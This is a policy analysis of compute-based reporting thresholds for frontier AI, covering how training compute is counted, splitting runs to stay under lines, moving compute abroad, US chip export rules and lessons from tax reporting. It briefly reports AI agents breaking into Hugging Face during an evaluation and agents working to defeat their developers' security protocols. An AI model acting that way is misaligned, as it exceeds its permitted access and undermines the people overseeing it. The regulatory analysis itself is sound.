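A developer can also end up below a line because of how it counts compute. SB 53's definition, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces, includes "integer or floating-point operations" from the original training run. It also includes those from any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

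Under this definition, a model's total includes the total of the model it was built from. If a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on an original run and 10^25 on each later update, the third update brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the reporting line. A rule applied to each run separately would not cover that model.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses pretraining loss as a possible basis for limits on frontier AI. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before later training begins. It does not register reinforcement learning at all, so it would miss much of a model's ability, a large share of which now comes from later training. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

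Synthetic data is harder to classify. Developers often train one model on text generated by another, and generating that text can take a lot of compute. SB 53's definition doesn't mention synthetic data. In the EU, the AI Act's recitals count synthetic data generation toward the cumulative total, along with pretraining and fine-tuning, and the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines follow them.

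Whether a rule counts the compute used to generate training data can determine whether a model crosses the reporting line. Suppose a model used 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1.5 × 10^25 for generating training data. The total is 9 × 10^25 without the synthetic data and 1.05 × 10^26 with it. If the line is 10^26, only a rule that counts synthetic data generation would cover the model.

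Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Without this limit, a small firm that spent a few thousand dollars adapting a very large model could have all of the original's compute counted as its own, and take on all the duties that follow. But several modest changes by different firms can add up without any of them having to report.

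Even when everybody agrees on what to include, the total is an estimate. One method uses the size of the model and its training data. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) gives the standard approximation of six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^25 operations. Another method uses the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. If 25,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, run for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, they perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations.

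These two estimates agree to within 5%, but at 47% of maximum speed the hardware method would give slightly more than 10^26. The European guidelines accept an error of up to 30%. That is realistic, but a model reported at 9 × 10^25 might have used nearly 1.2 × 10^26. A developer with a reason to prefer the lower figure can often find an honest method that produces it. A regulator can limit this freedom by naming one default method and requiring developers to keep the logs behind their estimate.

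SB 53 counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. Chips usually perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's Rubin chips perform them 4.4 times as fast, according to a comment by the forecaster Vladimir Nesov on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Two models with equal totals can therefore have taken very different amounts of chip time to train.

The California Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the state's definition. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These aims conflict. A planned compute total is easy to know in advance, whereas a test of what a model can do would be a better guide to danger but usually couldn't be run until after training. A count that includes synthetic data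 is more complete but harder for outsiders to check.

### Splitting, and the cash rule

*Splitting* means dividing one activity into parts that each stay below the reporting line. According to modelling from 2026, developers can split a large training run at extra cost. That cost gives honest developers some protection from rivals who might try splitting, but legislators can't rely on cost alone to prevent it.

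American banking law has well-tested rules for people who split transactions to stay under a reporting threshold. A bank must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it must add together those made in a single business day when it knows they are by or for the same person. It is also a crime for a customer to break up transactions to evade the report. This is called structuring, and it is illegal even if the customer earned the money honestly.

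The cash rule thus combines aggregation with a purpose test. Under aggregation, the bank adds up the sums without asking why the customer came twice. The purpose test covers arrangements that aggregation misses, such as deposits spread over several days, but prosecutors have to prove what the customer intended.

The United States took decades to get that test right. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the customer knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, so prosecutors had to prove only that the customer meant to prevent a report. The easier test also applied to people who had done nothing else wrong. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax found that most of the structuring seizures in its sample involved legally earned money. Two years later Congress barred the tax authority from seizing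 money for structuring unless it came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime.

Adding up compute across runs should prevent most attempts to stay below a compute line by splitting up training. SB 53 already does this for successive training on the same model, whatever the developer's reasons. A purpose test could cover the remaining cases by treating runs as one if the developer separated them to stay below the line. The test would have to rest on evidence of intent, such as internal messages or an expensive arrangement with no technical benefit. Training in stages doesn't itself show intent, because most developers do it for good engineering reasons. Nesov thinks that both OpenAI and Anthropic now continue pretraining models they have already trained.

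Someone also has to notice when a developer has split a run into parts. Seferis and Fist compare this practice to structuring in banking, call it compute structuring, and examine whether cloud providers could detect it. They consider both divided runs and runs disguised as some other kind of computing, propose ways for providers to recognise each, and conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical to implement".

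Their conclusion rests on five assumptions:

| Assumption | How secure it looks |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run | Depends on how much compute such a run needs |
| Providers can record key measurements of each job without reading the customer's code or data | Providers already collect most of them |
| Providers can verify who their customers are | Providers already collect much of this information |
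| Providers can share information about large jobs with each other or with a central body | Only partly in place; the obstacles are political and legal |
| The customer wants the model within a reasonable time | Plausible for a company in a commercial race |

Sharing is the weakest of these today. A provider that sees only its own part of a divided run may have no reason to find it suspicious, so someone has to combine the companies' records to detect it. Seferis and Fist point out that this would take coordination between the United States, the EU and China, although they think providers might begin voluntarily.

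They count the method as effective if it forces an evader to spend three years or more training a frontier model, though they don't expect it to make an unreported one impossible. Training typically takes 100 days, and they assume that a developer will accept at most about 18 months. After three years, the frontier will have moved on. This goal is sensible if a model is worrying because it is ahead of all others, but it is less reassuring if the danger is a fixed ability, such as help with building a weapon, which is just as harmful three years late.

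The proposal also works through cloud providers, so it is less useful when a developer trains on its own chips. In that case the provider and the customer are the same company, so the company that has to detect the splitting also has a motive to do it.

### The models below California's line

California's definition had its first public test in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

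Either of two conditions in the Act could lead to that answer. The duty to report covers incidents that involve a developer's frontier models, so the 10^26 line applies. The incident must also be serious in one of the ways the Act lists. For example, loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a post on 4 December that relying on the compute line alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules (summarised in Chinese in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). If he is right, a model below the line took part in one of the year's most serious AI security failures. A lower line might still not have produced a report, because a break-in that injured nobody could have failed the test of harm. California may therefore need to change both the line and the test.

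McCandlish also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is information developers usually keep secret. Some took considerably less, and the models below that figure included ones that had advanced the frontier. backslashN reports that, according to a follow-up from McCandlish, the figure includes training after pretraining, so the low totals can't be explained by Anthropic leaving out reinforcement learning.

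The word "most" allows exceptions. Nesov noted in his reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 without contradicting the statement. Anthropic gave no figure for any individual model, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its models are just under the line or far below it.

In either case, a developer can build a leading model without any of the duties that SB 53 attaches to a frontier model. McCandlish expects the problem to grow because, he argues, many recent gains in ability have come from better algorithms, and AI systems are now taking over part of the research that produces those algorithms. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended a line of 10^25 for large developers.

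The disclosure also weakens the case for detecting splitting. If a leading model needs less than 10^26 operations, more than ten cloud providers may be able to host the training. backslashN similarly worries that international agreements based on watching large clusters will fail because smaller, unwatched clusters could soon train dangerous models. Nesov is less alarmed. He estimates that if the first Fable model took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10^26. That is an outsider's guess, but it shows how quickly the compute needed to match a model well above a fixed line can fall to that line.

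### Efficiency or avoidance

There are several reasons to doubt that Anthropic planned to keep most of its models below the reporting line, though a regulator who learns that most of them fall there might suspect it.

Developers were already building strong models with less than 10^26 operations before SB 53 existed. In March 2025, six months before the governor signed the bill, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). The timing suggests that SB 53 was not the reason, but an earlier reporting line may have had an effect, because President Biden's order had used the same figure since 2023. Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger, but most of its 2026 models were still below the line. Rapid progress in efficiency or a change of plan could explain that.

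OpenAI appears to have reduced training compute for efficiency. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, and attributed this to OpenAI's decision to focus on the later stages of training with a smaller model. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, so a company with hundreds of millions of users has a strong commercial reason to prefer them, whatever the law requires.

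Anthropic would also have gained little by avoiding the line. If even one of its models has crossed 10^26, the company is already a frontier developer and must publish a safety framework. Keeping its other models below the line would spare it some transparency reports and incident reports, which cost very little compared with a training run. McCandlish has also asked for a lower line, though he acknowledged that it could affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. A company that had worked to stay below the line would be unlikely to ask legislators to lower it.

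None of this shows how developers will behave once reporting has greater consequences. California is considering much stronger powers. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, cited AI agents that had worked to defeat their developers' security protocols. A group of experts then advised on new rules in a report published on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends mandatory standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, authority to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap AI systems that design their own successors.

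If the legislature attached those powers to models above 10^26, crossing that line, which now brings paperwork, would also bring a risk of losing the model. In the earlier algebra, a 2% chance of losing $400 million counts as a cost of $8 million, or 4% of a $200 million compute bill. Together with duties costing 1%, this would give every developer whose preferred run is up to 1.4 times the line a reason to train a smaller model. The baseline standards the state recommends for all AI companies would reduce this effect, because a duty that applies on both sides of the line gives developers no reason to stay below it. Setting several lines, with a smaller increase in duties at each, would help for a similar reason.

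### How a regulator would test for bunching

To look for avoidance systematically, officials would collect the training compute of every model they could, on both sides of the line. They would sort the models into bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale, such as 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 and 10^26 to 2 × 10^26. Then they would fit a smooth curve to the number of models in each band away from the line, and use it to predict how many models the bands near the line would contain if the line had no effect. Bunching would appear as more models than predicted just below the line and fewer just above it.

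A surplus of models just below the line could have innocent causes. Developers may like round numbers, or a popular cluster size may deliver slightly less than 10^26 operations in a typical training period. Officials could check for this by repeating the test at lines with no legal meaning, such as 3 × 10^25, and by comparing models from before and after the law took effect. The most convincing check would come when a legislature moved the line, because round numbers and cluster sizes would be poor explanations for a surplus that moved with it.

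This works well for tax because millions of people file returns. With only a few dozen models, it would usually miss avoidance even if avoidance were common. Suppose officials have figures for 40 models between 10^25 and 10^27, spread evenly on the logarithmic scale. About 15% of them, or six, should fall between half the line and the line. Chance alone would put nine or more there about 13% of the time. To keep the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%, officials would have to see at least 11 models there.

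If half the developers whose runs would have ended up between one and two times the line cut them back to just below it, the expected number in the band below would rise from six to nine. Officials would see 11 or more, and so detect the avoidance, only about 28% of the time. With 400 models and the same behaviour, they would detect it more than 95% of the time.

The shortage of models just above the line makes avoidance a little easier to detect. If 12 models lie within a factor of two of the line, chance alone would put ten or more of them below it about 2% of the time. If half the developers who would otherwise land above the line cut back to stay under it, that would happen about 39% of the time. This is better than 28%, but officials would still miss the avoidance more often than not.

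The test would be even weaker with real data. A few companies build most of the leading models, so 40 models might reflect the decisions of only eight or ten management teams. An error of 30% in the compute figures would make the surplus harder to see and move some models across the line. Neither California nor the EU collects figures from developers that stay just below its line. A regulator that wanted to run the test would have to ask developers for the compute totals of models well below the line, perhaps in a short filing with no other consequences.

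With so few developers, officials can examine each decision individually instead. A large training run produces budgets, chip reservations and forecasts of the model's performance at a given size, mostly before training begins. An inspector with access to these records could compare the planned compute with the final total and ask the engineers about any difference. A plan that dropped from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 9.8 × 10^25 after the lawyers reviewed it, with no technical explanation, would be stronger evidence of avoidance than a histogram of the whole industry.

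## Covering computing that moves abroad

The budgets and chip reservations that an inspector would want to see may be in another country. A developer can rent chips in one country, employ its engineers in another and sell the model in a third. Legislators therefore have to decide which of these connections to their country bring a training run under its law.

| What brings a run under the law | What moving achieves | What enforcement takes |
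|---|---|---|
| The chips' location | The duty ends once the run moves to another country | Site visits and electricity records; fairly cheap, but only at home |
| The developer's home country | Nothing if only the chips move; the duty may end if the parent company moves | Tracing ownership, often through several countries |
| The chips' origin | Nothing, unless the developer switches to chips from another supply chain | Tracking chips after their sale, with help from exporters and foreign operators |
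| The market for the model | Nothing, unless the developer gives up that market | Getting documents from companies abroad, backed by the threat of lost sales |

### Location and headquarters

Large data centres are hard to hide from their host country because they need planning permission and a big grid connection. Singapore's draft Digital Infrastructure Bill relies on this visibility (Oladimeji, July 2026). It would require a licence for data centres above 10 megawatts that serve outside customers, and create a separate licensing scheme for those between 3 and 9 megawatts. If each AI chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 10 megawatts supports about 7,000 chips. The bill concerns security and resilience rather than training, but a compute law could also license data centres by power capacity. Such a law would not cover a developer that rented its chips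 in another country.

A law based on the developer's home country avoids that problem but requires officials to know who owns each developer. The United States has used a headquarters test for chip buyers since November 2023. Sellers need a licence to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company itself is elsewhere. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to restate this rule in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to get high-end chips.

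Companies can also change their home country on paper. Around 2000, several American companies moved their legal headquarters to places such as Bermuda to reduce their taxes, while their staff and factories stayed where they were. In 2004 Congress began treating the new foreign parent as American for tax purposes if the old shareholders still owned at least 80% of it. A compute law based on headquarters would probably need a similar provision.

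### The European market and models used in-house

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. According to the law firm Freshfields, placing a model on the market means making it available for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, for example through a cloud service, a chatbot or a copy on a customer's own machines. A Californian developer that sells in Europe therefore gains nothing under the Act by moving its training from Texas to Brazil. The law firm Weil notes that an American provider can stay outside the Act by excluding use in the EU, but it then loses its European customers.

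The Commission can't send inspectors into a data centre in Texas as it could into one in Ireland. It relies on what the provider submits. Its leverage comes from the provider's wish to keep selling in Europe, so it is weakest for a model that the developer never sells.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such models. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model available only within the company that developed it. Weil reads the Act as generally not applying to purely internal use, unless the model is essential for providing a product or service or affects people's rights.

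The opposing case has grown stronger since the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's technical report found that a research model used only inside the company had played the widest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues from this finding that companies cannot assume their in-house models fall outside the EU AI Act. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, had already set out four readings of the Act's scope provisions that would include internal deployment, and tested them against the likely objections. The most complex objection rests on the Act's exemptions for models developed and used solely for scientific research, and for research and testing before a model reaches the market.

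Coverage depends largely on how "essential" is read. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write training code and generate data for a model it sells in Europe. The commercial model might not exist without the internal one, which suggests that the internal model is essential to the product. But customers never use the internal model, and the same reasoning could make almost any development tool essential. The narrower reading fits ordinary usage better, but it leaves out models that may be more capable than anything on sale.

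A developer that prefers not to report has a reason to adopt the narrower reading, and the Commission might never learn that the model exists. California avoids this problem because its definition depends on having trained a model, and its larger developers must summarize the risks of internal use whether or not they sell anything.

### The American chip rule of November 2026

US chip controls can apply even to chips made abroad if they depend on American technology. For years, however, the controls covered the hardware but did not restrict remote use. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* recounts that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could therefore rent one abroad. According to an article on MEXC,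 contracts worth more than $1.2 billion and linked to the Chinese technology company Tencent covered a large share of 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Japan when China could not import them.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closes much of that route. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. BIS decides applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

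"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Running at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, those chips would need about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the European threshold for training, and more than ten years to perform 10^26, the Californian one. The federal threshold for chips is thus much lower, and it would cover many customers that could never train a frontier model on the chips they rent.

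Two provisions make it harder to avoid the rule by changing where the computing is done. Data centres networked to work as a single unit count together. The licence requirement also applies when an existing data centre starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold, even if its operator had no part in the original export.

The rule requires operators, exporters and chip foundries to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. An operator also has to find out how much computing its customers receive. It can't avoid this by choosing not to look, because US export law infers knowledge from deliberate ignorance. To serve a Chinese company above the threshold, it has to apply to BIS for a licence, which discloses the business and can lead directly to refusal.

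Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Some may hesitate to apply because an application could give BIS evidence of past business that it might treat as a violation. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule makes significant but contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments.

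The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts chips for companies with an American headquarters or parent if the exporter files reports. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Exporters have good reason to file them because doing so avoids the licence requirement. Other compute laws could use the same approach if officials are willing to give companies that report permission by default.

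The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled relocation more directly. Certain large companies with general authorisation would have had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, and BIS could have responded by requiring a licence. Those based in the United States or a listed partner country would also have had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in those countries. BIS never enforced the rule, and the November rule formally rescinds it, so nobody knows whether companies would have given honest notice.

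Controls based on a chip's origin work only while buyers need chips made with American technology. A Chinese developer that switches to domestic chips is no longer covered by the rule, although it may have to accept slower hardware. Officials can also lose track of a chip after its first sale. On 23 November BIS put seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List, its list of firms that need a licence to receive American goods, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). Three of them had Megaspeed in their names. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips.

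### How far money moved when banks began to share information

Tax evasion provides better evidence on how people respond when information starts to cross borders. In 2009 the G20 countries pushed tax havens to sign treaties requiring them to hand over bank information on request. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) compared the deposits that residents of each country held in each haven before and after the two signed a treaty. A typical treaty reduced those deposits by about 11%. The money moved to havens that had no treaty with the saver's country instead of returning home, so the least cooperative havens gained the most deposits.

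According to the Financial Transparency Coalition's *The End of Banking Secrecy?* (2012), the wealth manager of one of France's richest people was taped discussing $160 million in undeclared Swiss accounts after France and Switzerland amended their treaty. He thought it was too risky to leave the money there or bring it back, and suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay.

Most tax evaders did not respond to the treaties, however. In their working paper, Johannesen and Zucman described the relocation of deposits as modest and limited to a minority. Deposits are also far easier to move than data centres. The low response may be partly because the treaties were weak. A tax office could request information only about someone it already suspected, so many account holders could reasonably expect to escape inquiry.

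Later agreements made the exchange automatic. The US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010 requires foreign banks to report their American customers. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which began in 2017, banks in more than 100 countries and territories report foreign account holders to their own tax office every year, and that office passes the information on. In a 2019 study for the OECD, O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer found that automatic exchange was associated with a 22% fall in foreign-owned deposits in international financial centres. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) estimated that offshore deposits fell 11.5% after countries adopted the standard. Some countries ran amnesties at about the same time, so relocation was not the only possible cause.

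Casi and colleagues also found signs that money had moved to the United States, which doesn't take part in the standard. De Simone, Lester and Markle (2020) found that after FATCA, Americans withdrew money from accounts in tax havens, but investment grew in property and art, which banks don't report. More Americans also gave up their citizenship, the connection FATCA depends on.

Automatic exchange among many countries therefore seems to have worked better than a patchwork of treaties, but some evaders found gaps in each system. They owed tax on the money they were hiding and could face severe penalties. Savers who had declared their accounts had much less reason to move them, which suggests that the tax and penalties, rather than the reporting itself, drove most of the movement.

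### What Chinese bitcoin miners did

China's ban on bitcoin mining is the closest case from computing. Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that compete to solve puzzles for a reward in bitcoin. The central government announced a crackdown in May 2021, and over the following weeks the main mining provinces ordered operators to shut down. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of the world's mining power from the internet addresses of machines connected to several large mining pools.

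| Date | China's estimated share | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | About 75% | Mining was concentrated in China |
| May 2021 | 44% | The crackdown began |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | Provinces had ordered shutdowns |
| September 2021 | 22% | Mining reappeared in the data |
| January 2022 | 21% | China was second to the United States |

Many machines left. The American share of world mining power rose from about 17% in April to 35% in August, and Kazakhstan's more than doubled. Total mining power fell by about half after the crackdown but recovered by the end of the year.

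The zero was almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge researchers thought many miners had probably stayed in China, used foreign proxy services to hide their location, and then become less careful as the months passed. With the most efficient machines then on sale, China's estimated mining power in September would have needed about 900 megawatts of electricity. The ban failed to eliminate mining, even though mining uses so much electricity, and it made the data on where mining took place less reliable.

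Frontier developers would find both responses harder than the miners did. A mining machine needs little more than electricity and an internet connection, and miners have no customers to keep. Because each machine works independently, miners can spread them across hundreds of small sites, whereas large training runs work best when thousands of chips are linked closely together. The miners also faced a ban, so their exodus shows how quickly computing can move when the alternative is closure, but it is weak evidence of how a company would respond to a reporting requirement.

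### Does reporting alone drive developers abroad?

The claim that reporting requirements drive computing abroad does not separate the cost of the report from the cost of what might follow. A run of 10^26 operations on 25,000 chips takes about 116 days if each chip averages 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the cluster draws 35 megawatts and uses about 97 million kilowatt-hours. A one-cent difference in the price per kilowatt-hour therefore changes the electricity bill by about $970,000, almost the same as the $1 million filing cost assumed earlier. If the chips rent for $2 an hour each, a single day's delay costs $1.2 million.

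A developer that moved this run only to avoid filing would lose money if the move delayed the run by one day. But if a report can lead to a restriction, a 5% chance of losing $400 million is an expected cost of $20 million, equal to nearly 17 days of delay, and a 20% chance is equal to more than two months. A developer might accept a delay that long if the law didn't apply abroad and the new host country was less likely to restrict the model.

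Such a host is hard to find. KWM's *Data Centre APAC Regulatory Guide 2025* (2025) reports long approval and connection times for data centres across the Asia-Pacific region, where many jurisdictions require a study of the effect on the power supply before granting a connection. Singapore stopped new data centres in 2019 because of limited land and power, and only partly lifted the halt in 2022. The American chip rule also requires licences or monthly reports for shipments to five of the possible destinations, so a developer that moves to avoid one reporting duty could trigger another.

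A developer can move its chips abroad without moving its staff, because engineers can manage a distant cluster over a network. But a law based on the developer's home country would still apply, and persuading hundreds of researchers to emigrate would cost far more than a filing. Customers are even harder to replace. For a developer with a tenth of its sales in Europe, leaving would make sense only if it expected to lose a very large amount from European regulation.

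Companies sometimes keep products out of a market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Its dispute with European regulators at the time was over whether it could use people's posts as training data, not over reporting requirements.

The claim is more plausible for decisions about where to build. A data centre lasts for many years, and a company choosing a site may see a reporting law as the first step toward restrictions. The law could then affect where the company builds next without moving its current runs. Officials would see this effect only slowly, and would have trouble separating it from the effect of cheap electricity.

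### What states would have to share

A training run split across countries can exceed a reporting threshold in total while staying below it in each country. If a developer performs 4 × 10^25 operations in each of three countries, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, but each government sees less than half of California's threshold. To add the parts together, governments would need a common identifier for the developer and its ultimate parent, the dates of each job, the number and type of chips, and the operations performed. They would also have to count operations the same way, including any used to produce synthetic data.

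The Common Reporting Standard, under which governments automatically exchange financial account information, is a workable template for sharing records of computing done abroad. Data centre operators would report large jobs to their own government, which would automatically forward the records to the customer's home country. Exchanging records only on request would repeat the weakness of the 2009 tax treaties, because a government can't ask about a job it doesn't know about.

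Exporting countries would have to share their records too. On 1 December 2026, Malaysia asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). Malaysian minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers in the country. So even a host country that wants to cooperate may know less about its own data centres than the exporting country does.

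Comparing the two sets of records would also reveal some of the gaps. Fisman and Wei (2004) did this for trade between Hong Kong and China, and found that the gap between Hong Kong's recorded exports and China's recorded imports was larger for goods that China taxed more heavily. For chips, suppose exporters record 50,000 shipped to a country whose data centres declare 38,000. The missing 12,000 could perform 10^25 operations in about 24 days, on the same assumptions about speed. Some might be in warehouses or broken, but officials would know how many to ask about. They would still need inspections to prove that the declarations were complete.

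A country outside the agreement would supply no declarations to compare, so officials would have to look for other signs that computing had moved there, such as a jump in chip imports or new data centres whose customers are shell companies with foreign owners. Chip imports could also rise simply because the country has cheap electricity, so officials would need to look at who was using the chips.

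Members could put pressure on countries that stay out, as the G20 did with tax havens. Under the American rule, countries that tolerate evasion already risk import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower export control status. This pressure works on small hosts that need American chips. It would do little if the country staying out were the United States or China, which had about 75% and 15% of the computing power of known AI supercomputers in Epoch AI's 2025 data.

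## Choosing who files the report

Before governments can exchange records of computing, some company has to supply them. The developer knows most about a training run, but the cloud company that rents out the chips and the firm that sold them also hold useful records. *Third-party reporting* is reporting by someone other than the regulated party. Employers do this when they tell the tax office what they paid their staff, and a cloud company would do it by telling officials how much computing a developer used.

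The AI laws in Europe, California, New York and Illinois all require the developer to report, though the developer has the most to lose from a restriction. Tax offices long ago stopped relying on the taxpayer alone, and their records show that reporting is much more accurate when there is a second source.

### What tax offices learned

The best-known evidence comes from a Danish study, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), of a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

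In the working-paper version of the study, the audits found an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that employers, banks and other third parties had already reported, and 37% for income that appeared only on the taxpayer's own return. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so overall evasion was about 2%. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of their self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where the auditors had found almost nothing to correct.

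American figures show the same pattern. IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), from the US tax authority, gives the share of income that taxpayers misreport at three levels of outside reporting:

| How the tax office learns of the income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Third parties report it and withhold tax from it, as with wages | 1% |
| Third parties report it but withhold nothing | 6% |
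| Third parties report little or nothing, as with a sole trader's profits | 55% |

These rates come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016. Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS has delayed the update it had planned for autumn 2025. EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reports that the update was still missing in mid-November 2026.

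The 55% also includes an IRS estimate of what auditors missed, based on how much more its best examiners would have caught. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, this adjustment raises the estimated tax lost on sole traders' income from $34 billion to $80 billion a year. The total also includes honest mistakes, which the IRS can't reliably separate from evasion, but even half of 55% would be far above 1%.

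Neither country assigned third-party reporting at random. Self-employed people may differ from employees in their honesty, or in how hard they find the paperwork, so who reports may not explain the whole gap. An experiment in Chile provides better evidence of cause because it compares different transactions within the same firm.

Chilean firms pay value-added tax on their sales minus the cost of their inputs. A firm that buys from another therefore wants a receipt to reduce its own tax, and that receipt is also evidence of the seller's income. A shopper has no such reason to ask for one. Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, had the tax authority send letters warning of a higher chance of audit to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, and compared those firms with about 307,000 that received no letter.

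The median firm's declared tax rose by about 12%, and the effect faded over about 15 months. The response was much weaker for sales to other firms than for sales to consumers, even within the same firm. Receipts make evasion on sales to other firms easier to catch, so a firm that had been hiding both kinds of sale equally should have corrected its sales to other firms more. The most likely explanation is that the receipts had already discouraged most of that evasion.

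In a second experiment, the authority announced audits to half of a group of 5,600 very small firms that it suspected of evasion. The notified firms' suppliers, whose sales appeared in the books to be inspected, then paid more tax, while the firms' customers did not. Pomeranz concludes that a paper trail works only together with a credible threat of audit, and that it is misleading to call the tax "self-enforcing," as is common. Most Chilean firms never sent their receipts to the tax authority, but expecting that someone might check them was enough to discourage evasion.

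### Why a second reporter is hard to corrupt

A taxpayer and a third party could agree to submit the same false figure. *Why can modern governments tax so much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2016) shows that third-party reporting would achieve nothing if such collusion were easy. In their model, a large firm can't run without accurate records, and many employees use them. Any one of those employees can reveal the true figures, on purpose or by accident, so collusion becomes harder to sustain as the firm grows.

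The Chilean receipts illustrate another reason, which doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. In a sale between two firms, the buyer gains by overstating the price and the seller by understating it, so no false price would benefit both.

Compute has some of the same advantages. A cloud company meters its customers because it wants to be paid, and overcharged customers will complain. Developers also want their cloud bills on record, because the bills reduce their taxable profit. A large cloud company has thousands of employees, along with auditors and shareholders who expect its revenue to match its contracts.

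When the bill becomes a regulatory report, the cloud company and its customer still disagree about the price, but both would prefer officials to see a low figure if a high one can bring a restriction. Taking the figure directly from the invoice is therefore safer than asking the cloud company for a separate estimate. Lowering the invoice would cost the cloud company revenue, and keeping two sets of books would also expose both companies to liability under tax and accounting law.

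### What each company can see

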